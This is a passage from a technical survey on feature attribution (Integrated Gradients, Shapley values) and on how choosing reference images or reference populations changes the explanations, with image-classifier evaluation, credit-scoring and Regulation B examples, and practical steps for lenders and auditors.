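In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) ran a harder test, blending sets of four ImageNet images with the same predicted label in varying proportions. Depending on the classifier, only 6.5% to 41.5% of the sets kept that label in every blend checked. A set failed if even one blend changed the label, so most individual blends may still have kept it.

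A stable label is weak evidence that IG is reliable, because gradients can be arbitrary even where the score is constant, as in the sine-wave example. Both studies also blended images of the same class, but an IG reference usually belongs to another class or to none.

Several researchers have therefore tried to make the path pass through more realistic images. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then decodes it. The path follows the shortest curved route between two codes, and the decoder turns the codes along it into images. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues also build the path from codes, but at each step they change only the parts of the code to which the classifier's score is least sensitive. They report better results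 than earlier path methods on several datasets and classifiers. The path still starts at the reference image, so a black reference remains as unusual as before.

Kavak and Wachinger tested whether curved paths help when the endpoints stay the same. They used two image generators that turn noise into pictures. Running a generator backwards from a photograph gave them a noise image and a curved path between the two, which they compared with the straight line between the same endpoints. Each generator had 48 comparisons, covering different datasets, classifiers and measures:

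| Generator | Straight line better | No clear difference | Curved path better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Diffusion model | 33 | 12 | 3 |

Curving the path did not consistently improve results, and with the diffusion model it usually made them worse. The images along these curved paths are partly noise, so neither path ran through ordinary photographs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these particular generators than against realistic paths in general. Kavak and Wachinger did not test the autoencoder methods.

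Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the path for a reason other than realism. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, they point out that a straight line adds an image's outlines and its finest texture at the same rate. Fine texture can produce erratic gradients, so they add the dominant patterns first.

### Deletion and insertion need a blank image too

Deletion and insertion tests must replace the missing pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best. Suppose a linear classifier scores a two-pixel photograph as $x_1+2x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the photograph's pixel values are (0.9, 0.6).

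| Replacement colour | Fall in score, pixel 1 | Fall in score, pixel 2 | Best pixel to delete first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 1.2 | Pixel 2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 | Pixel 1 |

The drops in score equal the IG attributions computed with the replacement colour as the reference. So whether the test replaces pixels with black or grey, IG with a reference of the same colour does best.

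Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) study this dependence in detail in *Back to the Baseline*. They prove that IG and three other methods give the best possible deletion score for a linear model and a fill of zero. They also claim that the plain gradient is best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, but the proof has a sign error. Such noise adds half the pixel's weight to the expected score, so the best order starts with the lowest weights, the reverse of the gradient's ranking. The general point still holds, as the two-pixel example shows.

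Picard and colleagues scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50's ImageNet predictions using 11 replacements, and 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer's predictions using nine. The replacements included single colours, noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. For both classifiers, the attribution methods' ranking on the deletion metric changed greatly with the replacement.

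Insertion rankings were steadier, especially for the ResNet50, but this is because insertion rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal to the classifier. Insertion starts from a completely blank image, and about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to the data. Picard and colleagues subtracted one score from the other for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, but the rankings still depended on the replacement. Yang and colleagues' combined measure is a similar subtraction.

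The same problem affects Kavak and Wachinger's comparison of references. They used the average training colour as the fill, partly to avoid favouring the black reference. But their noise images average to mid-grey (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is close to the ImageNet fill of 0.41 to 0.49, depending on the colour channel. For a linear model, the test would favour the noise reference almost by construction. The training images also average to roughly the fill colour, so the choice of fill could help explain why black did badly, but not why noise beat photographs.

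### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in the pixels while keeping the resulting image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the classifier's raw class scores fall as the replacement covers more of the image, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation.

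None of the 11 replacements did well at both removing information and keeping the image close to the data. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the data. The ResNet50 confidently assigned several of the blank images to a class. If such an image already scores highly for the class being explained, using it as an IG reference has the same drawback as using the blurred dog.

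Filling the gap with a realistic picture from a generative model fails in another way. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies a husky by the snow behind it. When the test deletes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with snow again. The classifier's score hardly changes, so the snow wrongly appears unimportant.

Their solution is a blank image made for each classifier. They search for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer:

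$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\Big\|g\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $g$ is the network up to that layer, $r$ is the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, and $\varphi$ holds the phases, which determine where the light and dark patterns fall. The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal F^{-1}$ combines $r$ and $\varphi$ into an image. The search changes only the phases, so the image has the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the dataset's photographs have on average. The resulting images differ greatly between classifiers.

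Picard and colleagues found that this image gave a better trade-off than the fixed replacements, but its design makes it score well on both measures. With no activity in the second-to-last layer, the class scores fall to fixed constants, so the image removes information almost by definition. Its distance from the data is then no greater than that of the training image with the weakest activity in that layer, but this distance is a poor measure of whether it looks like a photograph. The search may also fail to find the best image. Picard and colleagues designed the image for deletion and insertion and did not test it as a reference image for IG, which would still assign zero attribution to pixels that match it.

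Another option is to train the classifier on partly blanked images. Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They tried the equivalent with text classifiers, adding a copy of every training example with most of its words removed and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the classifiers much more robust to missing words. With an image classifier, the attributions would describe the retrained version, so they wouldn't help someone explain a decision the original had already made.

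## Credit scoring: choosing the reference population

Lenders can use any past applicant as a reference point, whereas a natural reference point for a photograph is hard to find. Lenders must therefore choose which applicants to use, and their choice can change the reasons a declined applicant receives.

Merrick and Taly show this with a model that uses five features to predict whether a LendingClub borrower will default. They assumed that the lender accepts 15% of applications. One high-income applicant had a predicted risk of 0.28, too high to pass. They calculated interventional Shapley attributions for this score twice, first with all applicants as the reference population and then with only the accepted ones:

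| Reference population | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Sampling error can't explain the differences between rows, since the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.0007.

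The lender would also refuse 85% of the people in the first reference population, so that comparison mostly shows how this applicant differs from other refused applicants. The two largest attributions are the same in both rows, so a refusal letter with two reasons would be the same for either reference population. A letter with three reasons would differ, because the debt-to-income ratio stands out only in the comparison with accepted applicants.

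Merrick and Taly recommend choosing references to suit the question. If software gives a student's work a B+, they would compare it with work that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's. By the same logic, a lender should compare a refused applicant with people who were only just accepted, a narrower group than the accepted applicants in Merrick and Taly's own example.

### Repayers, defaulters and goalkeepers

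Lenders can also group past borrowers by whether they repaid. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, trained boosted trees on the Give Me Some Credit data and explained the score of one borrower, who had defaulted even though the model's prediction was close to the median.

When the borrower was compared with all applicants or with repayers alone, monthly income had the largest attribution and raised the predicted risk. When the borrower was compared with defaulters, income mattered less than serious late payments and the share of available credit in use. Credit use raised the predicted risk in the first two comparisons but lowered it in the third, presumably because this borrower used a larger share of their available credit than most repayers but a smaller share than most defaulters.

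The first two comparisons gave similar results because about 93% of the people in this dataset did not become seriously delinquent. By the weight rule from the hiring example, switching the reference population from repayers to all applicants moves each attribution only about 7% of the way towards its value with defaulters as the reference.

Woźnica and colleagues prefer the comparison with defaulters here, because the bank wants to know why the model did not predict a higher risk. This is sensible for reviewing a default the model missed, but it would not help a declined applicant, because it would list the ways they look safer than a typical defaulter. Lenders also know the outcome only for people who received loans, so neither repayers nor defaulters represent all applicants.

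The same paper's second example shows the effect of choosing references by their features. A regression model predicts footballers' market values, and the attributions explain its prediction for Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper whose reflexes are rated 82. When the references are all footballers, his reflexes add more to his predicted value than any other feature. They add less when the references are other goalkeepers, and they lower his predicted value when the references are the most valuable goalkeepers, because those players have better reflexes.

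All three attributions are correct, but only the last points to a possible area for improvement. Restricting the references to goalkeepers also avoids hybrid points such as a striker with a goalkeeper's reflexes. In lending, though, this kind of restriction can hide even a model's heavy dependence on sex, because sex receives zero attribution if every reference applicant has the same sex as the explained applicant.

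### What Regulation B accepts

American lenders have some official guidance on choosing a reference population. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues an official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The version published by the Federal Reserve, as amended effective July 18, 2025, describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a credit scoring system to choose the reasons for a refusal. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below a group's average. The group can be all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

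The two groups can lead to different reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 140 points and the passing mark is 150:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 52 | 75 | 23 | 55 | 3 |
| Use of credit lines | 38 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 50 | 0 | 47 | −3 |
| Total | 140 | 175 | 35 | 152 | 12 |

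Payment history is the main reason in the first comparison, and use of credit lines in the second. Both answers are acceptable under the commentary.

These shortfalls are feature attributions with the sign reversed. If a scorecard gives $s_i(x_i)$ points for factor $i$ and adds them up, then for any reference population $G$,

$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[s_i(X_i)\big].$$

Interventional Shapley and IG agree here because the factors don't interact. In a neural network or a forest, a factor has no point value of its own, so the lender needs an attribution method to divide the score. The result also depends on the path from the reference to the applicant and on the model's scores for inputs that mix the applicant's values with the reference's, neither of which affects the commentary's two methods.

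The commentary also requires the reasons to relate to factors that the system actually scores. This is a strong argument against using conditional Shapley values for refusal letters, because they can assign nonzero attributions to features the model doesn't use.

According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, its April 22, 2026 final rule amending Regulation B removed the "effects test" for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special purpose credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists the same three changes and gives the effective date as July 21, 2026. None of these changes concerns how lenders choose reasons for a refusal.

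### References near a neutral score

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes choosing references by their scores. If the question is why a score differs from the model's average, $f_0$, the references should be real cases that each score close to $f_0$. Scores across the whole dataset also average $f_0$, but they include very high and very low scores.

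To build the sample, the software calculates the gap $f(x_i)-f_0$ for every training row and selects the rows with gaps closest to zero, say 100 of them. It then slides this window up or down the list of scores until the average gap is as close to zero as possible. With several classes, each row has one gap per class, and the software shifts the window in the direction that reduces the gaps' combined size.

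One of Hentschel's own examples shows how much this can matter even without any hybrid points to worry about. The score is $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution, and its average is 2. The point (0,0) scores 1, so the attributions must add up to −1:

| References for the point (0,0) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hentschel's 101 near-neutral cases | −0.44 | −0.56 |
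| All possible cases scoring exactly 2 | −0.55 | −0.45 |

The second row follows from Hentschel's published averages, and the third comes from numerical integration. Feature 2 has an attribution of zero in the first row because its value, 0, is the population average. Most cases that score 2 have a feature 2 value above 0, so feature 2 accounts for about half of the difference in the other two rows.

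The last two rows should match, but they rank the features differently. Hentschel stresses that the method always selects the same sample from the same data and model, which removes the variation between random draws. However, the 101 cases come from a finite dataset. Another dataset from the same population would have produced different cases, and repeating the calculation on the same data would never reveal this error.

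Hentschel also tested the method on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, using a neural network with 98% test accuracy. The table shows how far each reference sample's average score was from neutral, and how much the attributions varied when the software built the sample again:

| Reference sample | Distance from neutral | Variation in attributions | Top ten pixels in common |
|---|---|---|---|
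| Black image | 2.13 | 0 | 100% |
| Average image | 0.83 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 random training images | 0.27 | 10% | 92% |
| 100 simulated images | 0.28 | 7% | 93% |
| 100 near-neutral training images | 0.16 | 0 | 100% |

The near-neutral sample does best on both measures, but this was almost guaranteed. The method chooses images to minimise the distance from neutral, and any sample built without randomness, including the black image, has zero variation. Saving one random sample and reusing it would also eliminate the variation. The experiment doesn't test whether the attributions describe the network better. An accurate network is confident about most digits, so the images closest to neutral are probably badly written ones.

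Hentschel acknowledges that hybrid points may be unrealistic even when every reference is a real case. But near-neutral references can make them less extreme. In the two-cluster experiment, a reference at the midpoint, (0.5,0.5), would have produced hybrid points at (1,0.5) and (0.5,1). If the clusters' spreads are standard deviations, the original data have about 90 training points per unit of area around these hybrid points, compared with half a point at the empty corners. The improvement depends on the data having cases between the clusters.

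If the software selects references by score, retraining the model also changes the reference sample, because the scores change. To compare two versions of a model, the lender should choose the sample once and use it for both.

### References at the decision boundary

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what kept them from passing, not why they differ from the average applicant. These are very different questions in Merrick and Taly's example, where the average risk was 0.14 but only the safest 15% of applicants passed, so an applicant of average risk would almost certainly have been refused too. Hentschel's neutral sample would compare one refused applicant with other refused applicants.

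Hentschel suggests choosing references near the decision boundary for this question. If $s(x)$ is the applicant's distance from the passing mark, each past applicant receives a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{s(x)^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $h$ sets the width of the group. An applicant at distance $h$ from the mark has 61% of the weight of one exactly on it, and an applicant at distance $3h$ has 1%. This is close to the second group in the Regulation B commentary, except that it also includes people who narrowly failed. The attributions add up to approximately the number of points the applicant was short.

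Hentschel contrasts using real applicants near the decision boundary with two earlier approaches. Izzo and colleagues construct a single artificial reference point on the boundary, which may not resemble any real case. Albini and colleagues generate a set of altered cases near the boundary, which requires a good model of how the features vary together. Using real applicants avoids both problems if enough of them are near the boundary.

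A classifier with more than two classes has more than one decision boundary, so explaining why it labels an image a 5 rather than a 9 requires different references from explaining why it labels it a 5 rather than a 4.

Boundary references have drawbacks too. When an applicant failed narrowly, their score is close to the references' scores, so large positive and negative attributions may nearly cancel. People may also find such explanations harder to use. One of the eight Shapley variants in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* takes its references only from cases with particular model outputs. It concentrated credit on the fewest features but was also the most sensitive to small changes in the input. Reviewers' odds of rating its explanations clear were 32% below average. These reviewers were judging whether cases were risky, so declined applicants might react differently.

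### Practical steps

The following steps are for lenders and auditors who use attributions on tables of data.

1. State the question before choosing the references. "Why did this applicant fail?" calls for people who just passed, and "Why is this risk above average?" calls for all applicants. In the scorecard example, the main reason for refusal depended on which of these groups the lender used.

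2. Use observed cases. Uniformly drawn values distorted the attributions in Merrick and Taly's income example, and k-means averages did the same in Hwang and colleagues' tests. Artificial noise did well as a reference for photographs, but there is no similar evidence for loan applications.

3. Report the weight of each rare group in the sample, next to its share of the population. On the probability scale, this weight limits how far the group can move an attribution. If the attributions explain log-odds, which have no such limit, check the group's scores as well.

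4. Show attributions by group, and again with each group left out. If a group has weight $w$ and its own average attribution is $\phi_g$, the attribution without it is $(\phi-w\phi_g)/(1-w)$. In Merrick and Taly's income model, capital gains had an overall attribution of −0.03. One cluster, with 4.4% of the references, had −0.70, and without it the attribution would be about zero. Education looked unimportant at −0.01, but this average concealed −0.47 in one cluster and +0.08 in another. Because they formed these clusters from the attributions themselves, large differences between them were to be expected. A lender should define groups in advance, for example by age or length of credit history.

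5. Check whether the model has training data near the hybrid points. For a tree, count the training examples in each leaf that the hybrid points reach, and look most closely at small leaves with large weights. For other models, train a second classifier to distinguish real rows from hybrids, as Zhao and colleagues did, and try it on held-out real rows too.

6. Compare Shapley's edge paths with a straight path, using IG for smooth models and GIG for trees. A large disagreement, as in the two-cluster experiment, is a reason to examine the scores at the hybrid points and the gradients along the line. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two methods match on many functions.

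7. Repeat the random draw, and report how often the main reasons change, since even the largest samples in Hwang and colleagues' tests did not always settle them. If the third and fourth reasons keep swapping places, say that they are about equally important.

8. Fix the sample and publish it before explaining any individual decisions. Otherwise, an analyst could try several reasonable populations and report the one that gives the most convenient answer. In the hiring example, the credit for being male was anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the reference applicant. Real applications contain private information, so a lender may have to publish the selection rule, date, size and group weights, and show the rows only to an auditor.

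For the final report, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which fall into three groups:

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and the score explained; the definition and grouping of features; the reference point or population |
| Method | How the method fills in missing features; its path or sampling plan; the axioms it satisfies; its approximation error and random seeds |
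| Evidence | Whether attributions change when the model's weights are randomised; measures of faithfulness and stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

The checklist is illustrated with a 14-feature credit-risk model, explained by TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference samples from the training data. Under approximation error, the example lists an exact calculation with "no sampling error". TreeSHAP is exact for the 1,000 rows it receives, but another 1,000 rows could give different attributions, so the example needs a confidence interval. The checklist also has no specific item for the weights of rare groups or for results with each group left out.

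### When rare cases belong in the sample

If the question is about the whole population, rare cases belong in the reference sample at their true weight. Leaving them out or giving them extra weight changes the population the sample represents. A random draw can miss a small group or overrepresent it, so it is better to sample each group separately and then weight the results by the groups' real shares.

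Sometimes the question is about rare cases, as in the hiring example, where the auditor makes a comparison with a woman who lifts well. A lender explaining a refusal to someone with almost no credit history might use accepted applicants with equally short histories as the reference. A group that is rare now may also become common, for example when a lender enters a new market.

In these cases, the lender should treat the rare group as a separate reference population and report its attributions separately. Mixing the group into the main sample at 5% or 25% would make the attributions depend on an arbitrary weight. If the group has only a few members, the lender should report the comparison with each one, because their average could be very uncertain.

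Errors, by contrast, such as an income with an extra zero or a leftover test record, don't belong to any population a lender would want to use. The lender should remove such rows by a written rule before seeing the attributions, because deleting rows that produce strange explanations could hide a fault in the model.

### What these attributions cannot establish

Even a well-chosen reference population doesn't tell an applicant what to change. Suppose a model uses only income to predict the probability of repayment. The applicant earns 30,000 dollars and the reference applicant earns 60,000. Here are two possible models:

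| Income (dollars) | 27,000 | 30,000 | 33,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

Income has an attribution of −0.30 in both models. A raise of 3,000 dollars would improve the applicant's score under model A but lower it under model B.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general theorem about this problem for every method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution it would have had alone. Interventional Shapley and IG both meet these conditions.

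Suppose an auditor uses an attribution to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. The auditor's sensitivity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and the specificity is the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

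Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Like the example above, the proof takes any model behaviour near the applicant and adjusts the scores further away until the attribution has the desired value. This requires some of the reference population to lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and a type of model flexible enough to produce the adjusted scores, as neural networks usually are. If a lender builds the model so that more income can never lower the score, model B is impossible. The theorem then doesn't apply to that question, but the lender already knows the answer without an attribution.

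The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions are usually misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also claim an average-case result, that for models of the form $ax^n-x$ with random $a$, the attribution and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. As printed, the claim is missing a condition. It holds if the reference points average zero, but with $n=2$ and a single reference point at 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

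Their experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and IG were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising the feature would raise the score and at identifying the features that mattered most. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets. This is unsurprising because both tasks concern small changes near the explained point, while SHAP and IG compare that point with references that may be far away.

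A feature can receive zero attribution even when the model uses it. In Merrick and Taly's example, income received 0.00 in the comparison with all applicants but 0.02 in the comparison with accepted applicants. The nonzero value proves that the model uses income.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. Their calculations assume that a model's score can't change faster than its features do. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of cases where changing ten features by up to 5% could alter the score by more than 1%. For a single feature, five evenly spaced values would catch every such effect under the same assumption. Tree models break this assumption because their scores can jump, but those scores change only at the tree's thresholds. Testing one value between each pair of neighbouring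 thresholds, and one beyond each end, therefore covers every possibility for that feature.

A lender can rescore a declined application with changes the applicant could make. Related features have to change together. For example, paying off a loan lowers both total debt and the debt-to-income ratio. Woźnica and colleagues do a simple version of this test for their goalkeeper by graphing his predicted value as only his reflexes vary.

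To test for discrimination, an auditor can switch an applicant's recorded sex and leave everything else the same. In the hiring example, this lowers the score of the man being explained from 1 to 0, although being male received an attribution of only 0.05 when the reference sample matched the applicant population. The changed application is a hybrid point that matches no woman in the data, so the test shows how the model would treat such a woman, but not whether its prediction would be accurate. The test also misses discrimination through other features that reveal sex, so the auditor should also compare the scores and error rates of real men and women.
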